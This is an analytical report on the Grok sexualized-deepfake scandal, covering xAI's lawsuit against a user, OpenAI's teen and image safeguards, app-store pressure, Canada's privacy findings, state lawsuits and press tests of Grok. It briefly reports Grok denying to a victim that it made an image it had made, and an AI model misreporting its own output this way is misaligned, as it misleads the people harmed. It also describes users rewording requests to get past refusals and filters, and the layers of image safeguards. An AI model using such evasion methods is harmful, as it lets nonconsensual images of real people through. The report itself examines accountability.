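To show that the images were a pretext, Musk would need evidence that governments wanted to get rid of X for some other reason. X had quarrelled with regulators before, and the EU had fined it over its paid "verified" badges and lack of transparency. But Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked Grok in January, restored access within about three weeks, in Malaysia's case after X had added safeguards. Governments that only wanted an excuse to act against X would be unlikely to have restored access so quickly.

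### xAI sues a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a 67-year-old South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the suit is thought to be the first an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January warning and describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

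xAI alleges that between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 the man uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and had Grok turn them into sexual images and videos. It says that Grok refused on "numerous occasions" and that he kept rewording his requests until he got round the safeguards. These details, from Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, support the company's picture of a determined abuser. They also mean that, by xAI's own account, the misuse lasted ten weeks and continued for five weeks after the January announcement.

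xAI is suing the man for breach of contract. Its terms of service and usage policy forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualizing children, and it wants the court to declare that he broke them. It also asks for unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. In the complaint, quoted by Reuters in Brittain (2026), *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, xAI accuses him of a scheme to "weaponize" its tool that harmed real victims and exposed the company to "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

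xAI also wants the man to cover its costs if his alleged victims sue it, although Techdirt found no sign that any of them had. Under xAI's terms, users agree to indemnify the company, which means paying its losses and legal costs if somebody else sues over their activity. The clause covers claims "in any way related to" a person's use of Grok, so xAI could in principle invoke it against users who have broken no law.

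This turns Musk's view of responsibility into a contractual debt, but it does not remove xAI's liability. A victim never agreed to pursue the user instead of xAI, so she could still sue the company, which would then have to recover the money from him. Few individuals could pay for a large company's defence, let alone a class action. Tech Brew suggests that a win for xAI could set the precedent that users are responsible for how they use an AI product's built-in features. That seems too broad, since a ruling on this contract would decide only what a user owes xAI, not what xAI owes the people in the pictures. The closest parallel Tech Brew cites is a 2024 case in which Microsoft sued a group it accused of stealing access keys to an image generator, but nothing suggests that the man in South Carolina hacked Grok.

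xAI has used its terms against a person depicted in the images as well. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued it in New York in January over sexualized pictures of her. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaching its terms by bringing the case in New York, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

In the July complaint, xAI also says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected CSAM, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one known arrest for every 300 reports, though investigations take time and several reports may concern the same person. The figures are evidence of enforcement, but American law requires internet companies to report suspected CSAM (Michigan Public,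 2026), so the reports do not show unusual diligence.

Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms suing xAI on behalf of victims, disputes how useful the reports were. It says the national centre had found by early 2026 that the police could not act on 90% of them, because xAI left out the information needed to trace users. This is an allegation by an opponent in court, but if it is right, the number of reports is a poor measure of how much xAI helped the police.

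### Foreseeable and cheap to prevent

The toolmaker's principle is persuasive when the maker could not have foreseen the misuse, or could not have prevented it without making the tool worse for everyone else. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, so nobody blames the manufacturer for a stabbing. The principle is much less persuasive when the maker expects a particular abuse and could easily stop it.

xAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem. Besides the press reports of May 2025 and the warning letter that August, one of Gold's sources said that staff inside the companies had consistently raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content from Grok. DiResta and Szóka write that the use of image generators for harassment surprised nobody, although researchers had expected it to stay in obscure corners of the internet.

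A better argument for xAI is that safeguards have drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can certainly build a guardrail that checks an image for children and makes the model more cautious. He added that such checks slow down responses, require more computation and sometimes block harmless requests. The blocked requests may have mattered most to Musk, who had complained to xAI staff about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal, according to another of Gold's sources.

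## What OpenAI and other technology companies said

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly took the opposite position from Musk and advertised its restrictions. The Indian magazine Business Today interviewed Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and published the interview on 19 and 20 January 2026, a few days after Bengio's comments appeared. Business Today's *WEF Davos 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that child safety was "a major priority" and that OpenAI was introducing age verification, models for under-18s, parental controls and "prohibitions on companion-style bots for children". He also said OpenAI supported global standards and was working with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI, in the US, Britain, Japan and elsewhere.

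The magazine's headline places these remarks "amid Grok outrage", and the article describes the scandal at some length. Lehane does not connect his remarks to the scandal in anything the article quotes, and he mentioned neither xAI nor Bengio. Business Today's *AI Ethics And Regulation* (2026), a summary of the interview that appeared the day before, does not mention xAI or Bengio either.

OpenAI had also begun this work before the surge on X. It launched parental controls in September 2025 and published its rules for teenage users on 18 December. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* links those rules to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicide and psychosis. OpenAI therefore more likely acted because of complaints about its own product than because of Grok.

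### Safeguards for children who use ChatGPT

"Age verification" is a slightly misleading name for what OpenAI built, because the system mostly estimates users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on the same day as the Davos article, describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. If the model is unsure, the account gets the teenage settings. Verification is mainly for adults whom the model misjudges, who can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document. A teenager whom the model takes for an adult may never have to verify their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, says that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

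The "under-18 models" seem to be rules and filters more than separate models. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to the document governing how its models should behave. They call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. In August 2026 OpenAI combined these protections in a version of the chatbot announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system judges to be under 18, gets this version automatically.

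The August announcement also contains the closest rule to Lehane's ban on companion bots. The chatbot may not use romantic language with minors, and it is not supposed to make them emotionally dependent on it or suggest that it has feelings. These restrictions apply to one chatbot, while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to everyone who uses the company's tools. The policies prohibit "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" but do not mention companion bots as such.

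Such a rule seems hard to enforce. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a June panel in Paris on which Lehane also spoke, includes an example of the difficulty. Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of the organisation everyone.AI, read out a chatbot's reply to a teenager who had called it a best friend. The chatbot first explained that it was an AI system, then promised to always be there. Cerioli could not remember which company's model had produced the reply, but thought all the models did much the same.

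ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off features such as image generation, and receives an alert if trained reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. Parents cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, which describes the controls as of December 2026, a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified. OpenAI warned in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that its guardrails were "not foolproof". Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* reports that child-safety experts think the teenage version's default limits do not go far enough.

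### Rules for pictures of real people

None of these measures would have done much for the people in Grok's pictures. They protect children who use chatbots, but the victims on X were mostly adult women whose photographs other people had given to Grok. Grok could generate an undressed image of a woman who had never used it, and her own age settings would not limit what a stranger could request.

OpenAI's parental controls are somewhat relevant when pupils make sexualized images of their classmates, because a parent can turn off image generation and so remove one tool for making them. OpenAI leaves image generation on by default.

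OpenAI's rules on editing photographs are more relevant to what happened on X. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". The rule is broad enough to include a bikini edit that American law on intimate images does not cover, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the result is sexual. Read literally, it also forbids harmless edits made without consent.

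The usage policies of November 2026 are worded differently. They ban "non-consensual intimate content" and using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule is aimed at deception, so it would hardly cover pictures like those on X, which the Grok account posted under its own name. The rule on intimate content probably would, but the policies do not define "intimate", so people could still dispute whether it covers a picture of a woman in a bikini. The policies also prohibit harassment, which would cover many of the cases.

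OpenAI and Musk's companies had similar written policies. X already had a rule against sexualizing people without their consent when Grok was posting the pictures, so the practical question is whether the software refuses to make them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes how the company tries to make the product refuse requests. A language model reads the written request and can refuse it before an image is generated. A second model examines any uploaded photograph together with the request. This matters for nudification, because a user can upload a harmless photograph and ask for the person's clothes to be removed. The second model then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

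OpenAI tested the whole system with requests it had designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, 0.52% of requests to one version of the generator got a forbidden picture through, compared with 1.04% for another version and 2.07% for the previous generator. Those percentages are consistent with one, two and four pictures in a test of only 193 requests. OpenAI says the differences are not statistically significant.

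The results are decent evidence that the filters stop most requests for sexual images, even difficult ones. They are weaker evidence about the particular abuse on X, because the sexual category is not limited to real people. OpenAI counts "compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category that also includes religious satire. About 1.6% of requests in that category succeeded with the first version. The company has since released a newer generator.

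OpenAI's approach to Sora, its video generator, shows that filters do not solve the problem of recognising consent. In December 2024, Park (2024), then the company's head of policy for the US and Canada, told senators that only a small group of users could upload pictures of people, partly because of the risk of sexual deepfakes. Later, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could make videos from photographs of friends and family after attesting that the people pictured had consented. This requirement gives OpenAI grounds to punish users who lie about consent, but it does not stop them from making the videos.

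### Can the companies set the limits?

There is a serious case for letting responsible companies set their own limits. They see misuse first and can change a filter within days, while legislation takes months or years. Their rules can also be stricter than the law, as OpenAI's 2025 rule on editing photographs was. The benefit can extend beyond their own products. Park's letter cites a moderation tool that OpenAI offers free to other developers, and child safety principles that it has signed along with the charity Thorn. Regulators without this experience might well require measures that do not work.

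On the Paris panel, Lehane said that these decisions should ultimately come from "the democratic process". He proposed five protections for children who use AI, which he called a baseline and not a ceiling: working out users' ages, giving parents tools, keeping targeted advertising away from children, reminding them regularly that they are talking to an AI, and passing on dangerous conversations to somebody who can help.

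He also said in Paris in June that the national safety institutes had "really focused on what's called catastrophic risk", and asked for a new institute devoted to children. In January he had cited the same institutes as partners in setting standards. If he was right about their focus, they were not doing much about children's safety, and there is little reason to think they were doing more about sexualized images of adults.

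The main weakness of a voluntary limit is that the company can lift it. Park told the senators that OpenAI prohibited erotic content across all its tools. Thirteen months later the company was preparing to allow adult content in ChatGPT, as Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* reported. The change may be reasonable, since written erotica for adults need not harm anybody, but OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to make it. OpenAI's rules also do not apply to xAI.

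Critics can also object that statements like Lehane's are a form of lobbying. He is a veteran political strategist who earned the nickname "master of disaster" in the Clinton White House. *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, by the journalist Alex Heath in Sources, describes him applying campaign tactics to the AI race. Over breakfast in Davos, he compared the gathering to a presidential primary with OpenAI as the front-runner. Heath called his claim that advertising in ChatGPT served democratic access "a nice bit of spin". The Business Today interview was also partly commercial, since Lehane called India one of OpenAI's most important markets.

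Talk of global standards could serve the same ends. OpenAI could easily meet a standard modelled on what it has already built, while a small competitor without years of usage data would struggle to predict users' ages. Heath does not discuss child safety, so this is an inference from how OpenAI behaves elsewhere. A rule that suits OpenAI may still protect children if someone outside the company can check whether it works.

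Heath reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic criticized OpenAI over advertising that week, and that Anthropic's chief executive also attacked American chip sales to China. None of the remarks Heath quotes is about Grok.

### Apple and Google

Apple and Google had more direct power over xAI than its competitors did, because most people install phone apps through their stores. On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked both companies to remove X and Grok. Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google* records that the senators wanted the apps removed at least pending an investigation, and asked for a written answer by 23 January.

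Apple's and Google's app stores already prohibited this sort of content, so the senators were asking the companies to apply their own terms. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators also argued that inaction over Grok would undermine the companies' claim, made in public and in court, that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. They also pointed out how quickly the companies had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

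On 14 January, the day X announced its restrictions, campaign groups published an open letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The letter, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), called for a ban on Grok and also named X because the chatbot was built into it. The groups sent Google a matching letter.

Apple said almost nothing in public. Its account became public in April, when NBC News obtained its reply to the senators. According to 9to5Mac, Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, found that both apps violated its guidelines and required a plan for better moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes did not go far enough. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* quotes the letter on the next round: X had "substantially resolved its violations",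 but the Grok app "remained out of compliance". Apple rejected the Grok app again and warned that it could remove it. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a later version.

This account comes from Apple, which was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. But one detail fits independent reporting by The New York Times, which also found in January that the Grok app was lagging behind X.

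If the account is accurate, Apple put real pressure on xAI in January and got results faster than most governments can. But Apple, a private company, decided in secret what counted as good enough, and the women in the pictures had no way of knowing that anyone was pressing xAI on their behalf. Bengio's complaint in April about "private individuals" deciding matters for everyone else would apply to Apple too. Apple's leverage was also limited to its store, since anyone could still open X or Grok in a web browser.

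Much less is known about Google's role. iDrop News notes that neither Apple nor Google published a reply to the senators, and no letter from Google like Apple's has become public.

On 19 May, the American privacy group EPIC and a coalition of 55 organisations under UltraViolet's political arm asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. They said the companies' app stores still offered dozens of apps for making such images and were profiting from them (EPIC, 2026).

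## Did users or the product's design cause the harm?

Apple told the senators it had found a fault in two apps and made the companies fix it, while Musk's companies blame the apps' users. Both can be partly right, because each image requires a person to request it and a system to make it. How to divide the blame depends on which safeguards Grok had before the scandal, what the companies knew about the risks, and what happened when xAI added more protection.

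### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can stop an abusive picture at several points, from the model's training to the picture's publication. Most companies use more than one check because each misses something. Much of the public information about Grok's checks comes from interested parties. xAI described its safeguards to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada while he was investigating the company. Rios's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a California federal court on 23 January for an anonymous woman in South Carolina, lists the safeguards her lawyers believe xAI lacked.

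The first safeguard is the choice of training data. A model learns to produce the kinds of images in its training data, so removing sexual pictures before training makes it worse at producing them. Rios writes that OpenAI and Google do this and alleges that xAI did not. xAI sold a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity, so its model had evidently learned something about nudity. But Rios goes too far in claiming that filtering the data would have prevented the images on X altogether. The typical edit showed a woman in a bikini, and a model can learn what bikinis look like from holiday photographs that a filter for sexual content would probably leave in.

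A developer can also write standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the software attaches to every request without showing them to the user. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the passage Rios quotes gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions applied. A separate safety prompt ruled out CSAM, including fictional depictions, but according to Rios it did not tell Grok to avoid deepfakes of women. She concludes that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user wanted. Her conclusion goes further than the passage supports, because the passage only sets a default for the language model, and a filter elsewhere in the system could still block the image.

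xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it did have such filters, on both requests and finished images. Some were classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, which checked for key words such as "child". A key-word check is cheap and fast, but people can describe an undressed body without using any word on the list. The companies say this is what happened in late December, when "adversarial users" began disguising their requests in innocent-looking terms. Many users had no need for a disguise, though, because "bikini" is an innocent word too.

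OpenAI uses a stronger kind of check, which analyzes the uploaded photograph together with the request. xAI did not list one among its earlier safeguards. X could also have roughly checked for consent, because it knew which account had posted a photograph and which account wanted it edited. When the two differed, as they did in nearly all the @Grok posts Bouchaud examined, Grok could have refused to alter anyone's clothing. Matching accounts would not have proved consent, since people also post pictures of their friends, but this rule would have stopped much of the abuse and probably cost little.

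Another classifier can inspect the finished picture before anybody sees it. xAI said it had output filters and lists of digital fingerprints of known CSAM. The lists help when somebody uploads an old picture, but a newly generated one will not be on them. Rios alleges that xAI's image classifier was either missing or ineffective. It may also have worked as xAI intended. The @Grok account mostly stopped short of full nudity, which suggests that some filter was running but that xAI had set it to catch nudity, not the undressing of people without their consent.

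The remaining safeguards concern the product around the model. A company can limit how many pictures each account may generate. According to Rios, free users of X had a daily cap until 8 January, but a cap does little when many people join in. A company can also delay publication, for example by showing a picture only to the person who requested it until somebody reviews it. @Grok had no such delay. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* noted that Grok's pictures became public instantly, unlike those made with ChatGPT Images or Google's Nano Banana. xAI itself told the Commissioner that the account's function included "the automatic posting of that content on the X platform".

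Many companies hire outside experts to try to defeat a product's safeguards before its release, a practice known as red teaming. Rios alleges that xAI did not do this properly. She also cites a post from 24 July 2025, eleven days before the date she gives for the launch of Grok Imagine, in which a senior Grok employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. When an X user expressed surprise that xAI did any safety work, the employee answered, "working on it". The post is a recruitment notice and does not give the team's size, but it suggests that at least one senior employee thought the team was too small.

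### What the companies had assessed

Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne's findings of 11 June 2026 are the best public evidence of what X and xAI knew, because they draw on the companies' written answers and risk assessments. Dufresne opened the investigation on 15 January. He asked whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider that use appropriate. He also used public reports and studies, but lists no tests of Grok by his office.

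Both companies had carried out privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation works out how a product could harm people's privacy and how to prevent it. X wrote one for Aurora, the image model that xAI introduced in December 2024, but did not update it to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the newer model became available. In the update, X claimed that the scandal "evidences the effectiveness" of its procedure for responding to incidents, but Dufresne disagreed.

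xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It told Dufresne that the account involved no new processing of data and was just "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. Technically this is right, because the same model makes the picture whichever way the request arrives. But a picture posted beneath a woman's own photograph can harm her far more than one that stays in a private chat. Dufresne concluded that @Grok should have had its own assessment.

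xAI had foreseen the type of misuse but not its scale. Its assessment mentions that a model could generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation and blackmail. It rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. One of these was a limit on how many queries people could send without logging in. xAI expected the limit to push "bad actors" into using accounts that it could trace and ban.

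Limiting anonymous queries makes sense against a few people who want to hide. Dufresne found that xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make sexualized deepfakes. People who replied to @Grok already had X accounts, and many made their requests in public, so the limit was irrelevant to them. The companies still blame "bad actors" for the scandal, although xAI had planned for such people.

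### How the Commissioner divided responsibility

Canada's federal privacy law generally requires consent before an organisation collects, uses or discloses information about an identifiable person. Dufresne decided that a deepfake of a real person counts as such information, even though what it shows is false, because it appears to be about them. He also decided that the consent has to be express, because sexualized pictures are sensitive and can do serious damage, and nobody who posts an ordinary photograph expects a stranger to use it like this.

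The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people pictured, but argued that this was not their responsibility. xAI said that generating an image is a use of information by "the individual user who had entered the prompt". Both companies also argued that the law did not require them to get consent because users had personal or artistic purposes.

Dufresne rejected these arguments. He reasoned that users supply the photograph and the request, but the companies collect both and make the picture possible with a tool that they developed, host and offer as part of a business. This is an official answer to Musk's claim that users are responsible, but it applies only to the handling of personal information. He did not find that users were blameless, and he had no reason to decide how a court should divide damages between a user and a company.

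On the second question, he accepted that the companies had a genuine business interest in offering an image editor, and that it may be impractical for a social network to check whether everybody in a photograph has agreed to an edit. But he thought this difficulty made other safeguards more necessary, so a company that cannot verify consent should effectively prevent the tool from making sexualized deepfakes. He said the companies could not use the difficulty as an excuse, because it resulted from their own decisions about how to build and release the product.

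Dufresne's claim that the companies could have built a safer tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits" is the least well-supported part of his reasoning. He gives no figures, and extra checks have the drawbacks that Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, described. Still, xAI introduced stricter checks within about two weeks in January and continued to offer the product, so the cost can hardly have been prohibitive.

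Dufresne found that both companies had broken the rules on consent and on appropriate purposes. He also judged their January response insufficient, partly because they took more than ten days to introduce technical measures after starting their crisis procedure. X told him that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. He objected that it was unclear what total had been halved, and xAI provided no figures on how well its measures worked in the standalone app and website. AI Forensics had found a much larger fall in revealing images on X. The two results probably cover different things, but it is odd that the company's own figure shows the smaller improvement.

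His strongest recommendation was that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show him that the safeguards were sufficient. They refused, and said their newer measures made a suspension unwarranted. These included better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and a ban on non-paying users generating images in the Imagine tab of the standalone product. They agreed to the other four recommendations:

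- a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products
- an annual audit of the safeguards by an independent third party
- evidence that they regularly look for sexualized deepfakes without waiting for an incident
- a progress report on user warnings and on assessments before release.

The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics. Dufresne could not have forced a suspension because current law gives him no power to issue orders, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) points out.

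Dufresne called the changes encouraging but said the companies had not shown that they worked. He noted that the companies described what the safeguards "will improve", not what they had achieved. He therefore treated the complaint as justified and still unresolved. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) added that the measures should have been there "at the outset, not after the fact". Evidence of regular monitoring is due within six months of the report, or about mid-December 2026.

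### The American lawsuits

Dufresne found that the companies had not thought ahead. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, go further and allege that weak safeguards were a business decision. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges in the complaint quoted by Rankin that Musk's side "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to bring Grok to tens of millions of new users. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the missing protections were "considered a feature, not a bug", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. xAI denies that it was indifferent and says it acted promptly against misuse.

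Jones's evidence includes published instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that somebody is underage. This may be reasonable in ordinary conversation, because people often call adult women girls, and a chatbot that suspects every user is not much use. It is much riskier in a system that also edits photographs of strangers, where the wording of a request may be one of the few clues to a person's age. Jones also cites xAI's early promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject.

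The phrase "stripped out" implies that xAI once had better safeguards and removed them. Grok started refusing to undress women in May 2025 but was complying again by December, which is consistent with the allegation. But xAI changed its image model in between and may have failed to carry the refusals over, which would be careless but not a plan to profit from the images. Rankin notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations. Such reporting is good evidence of what Grok did, but internal company records would be better evidence of why.

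Because the states sued under consumer protection laws, much depends on whether the companies misled people. Jones alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about stopping edits of real people in revealing clothes, since users could still make such images through the app and website. He also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly shared ways round the remaining limits, and that restricting the function to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia wants the court to award $2,500 for each wilful violation, make the companies give up any profits from the violations, and prohibit further ones. Virginia would have to prove the number of violations at trial, but 10,000 would come to $25 million. Rankin says Oregon is asking for similar relief.

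State officials had warned the companies earlier. In January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation and distribution of the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon joined a letter to xAI from more than 30 attorneys general, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reports that Baltimore has also sued and that its case, too, is about marketing. The city objects that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people.

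Some of the private lawsuits challenge the product's design. Rios's first claim is strict liability for a defective design, and her other claims include negligence, defamation and the commercial use of people's likenesses. Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or meant harm. She argues that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits, that a feasible alternative existed, and that she was hurt by a use the maker intended or could have foreseen. Foreseeable misuse therefore does not excuse the manufacturer. Courts developed these rules mainly for physical goods, and how far they apply to a chatbot is unsettled.

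The defects Rios names are that Grok had no safeguard to ensure that people appeared in sexualized pictures only with their consent, that it made and distributed such pictures, and that it did not delete its posts when the person shown asked. Her client posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January and found a bikini version the next morning. She says that X at first refused to remove it and that more than a hundred people viewed it before it disappeared on the third day. When she complained to Grok, it denied having made the picture but still generated an apology.

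The case now has four plaintiffs, including one man. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three say Grok altered photographs they had posted on X. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child, and those pictures never appeared on X. If the allegation is true, her father is the kind of person xAI means by a "bad actor". But because her claim doesn't involve public posting, the remaining question is whether the model should have produced the images at all.

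xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas, citing X's terms of service, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. By the end of September he had refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July he had allowed the plaintiffs to remain anonymous because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, as reported by Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI has had more success in New York, where a judge declined in July to halt the transfer to Texas of another woman's lawsuit (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)). All of these are procedural rulings, which leave open whether Grok's design was defective.

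Two other proposed class actions concern child abuse images. In March, three young plaintiffs sued under laws on child sexual abuse material and California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026). Harrison Dupré reports that abusers used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. In the other case, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI reuses abusive output to train Grok. If she could prove that, it would be worse than failing to filter the training data, because each abusive image could make the model better at producing the next one. Jess Asato, a British MP, has brought a case in London that similarly tests the developer's liability.

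In the documents for its June stock-market listing, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Companies have to warn investors about possible losses, so the estimate is not an admission of fault.

### Tests after 14 January

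xAI said that from 14 January its new block also covered the private chat and the standalone app. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested Grok that week and again at the end of the month. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed, though all of them were in fact taking part in the test.

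The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). The drop may reflect better safeguards, but with samples this small it could also be chance.

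Some of the first requests may have reached Grok before the new block was fully in place, but that cannot explain the results of the second round, almost two weeks later. Even the refusals are weak evidence of a working safeguard, because Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it gave an error message, did not answer, or produced a picture of a different person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test did not measure how well Grok blocked it.

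The results also weaken the explanation that users were outwitting the system. The reporters stated openly that the subjects had not consented, which an abuser would have reason to hide. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, so an image tool could evidently recognise them as abusive. The Irish Examiner notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images at the earlier rate, so xAI had done most to prevent them where outsiders could see the results.

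Other checks in those weeks found similar gaps. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok images of people it suspected were minors. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but users could get round them with creative wording.

WIRED reporters reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website in June for *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) and found that dozens led to sexualized images and videos, including some made without the subject's consent. The people shown included celebrities and a member of Congress. The links were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such material is on the site. The pages had no dates, so some of the content could have been made before the January restrictions, although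 people had shared some of the links on X in the previous few days.

The material disappeared after WIRED contacted the companies, in the same week that the Privacy Commissioner published his findings. According to those findings, xAI said it had begun proactively checking social media for content that broke its rules. Reporters found dozens of such pictures on xAI's own site before the company did, which suggests that the checks were not working well. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit AI content for most of a decade, told WIRED that Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools.

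### What "bad actors" can explain

Users and the product's design both appear to have contributed. The number of images surged after Musk shared his bikini picture on 31 December 2025, although no new feature appeared that day, so users' interest clearly affected the volume. In January 2026 xAI tightened the safeguards, and the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell by about four-fifths. Users' interest presumably did not fall that much in a week or two, so the safeguards probably contributed to the drop.

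Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. The paywall of 8 January also changed who could make requests, and some people may have stopped because X had threatened to punish them. But Grok had also begun refusing requests in May 2025, before any paywall or threat. The simplest reading is that many people were willing to make these pictures whenever it was easy, and xAI could control how easy it was.

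"Bad actors" fairly describes people who keep rewording a request until they defeat a safeguard, and they deserve most of the blame for the result. The phrase fits much less well when a user asked once for an image of a stranger in a bikini, which was wrong but did not defeat any safeguard.

A rough calculation suggests how many pictures fall into each group. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualized images of women. If xAI had used filters that let through 2% of requests, about the rate at which OpenAI's previous image generator failed on deliberately difficult sexual requests, there would have been around 36,000. Persistent users would have pushed that number up by trying again, but most of the real requests were probably easier to catch than OpenAI's test cases. xAI could reasonably blame those 36,000 or so images on people who had worked to get past its filters,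 but it has no comparable excuse for the rest.

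## Did one company fail, or the whole industry?

Bengio blamed frontier AI companies in general, while most other critics of the images blamed xAI or Musk. Different predictions about xAI's competitors follow from these two views, and both are partly right. If only xAI failed, other companies' image tools should have refused the requests that Grok accepted. An industry-wide failure should produce similar abuse at other companies, for similar reasons.

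### Rivals that refused

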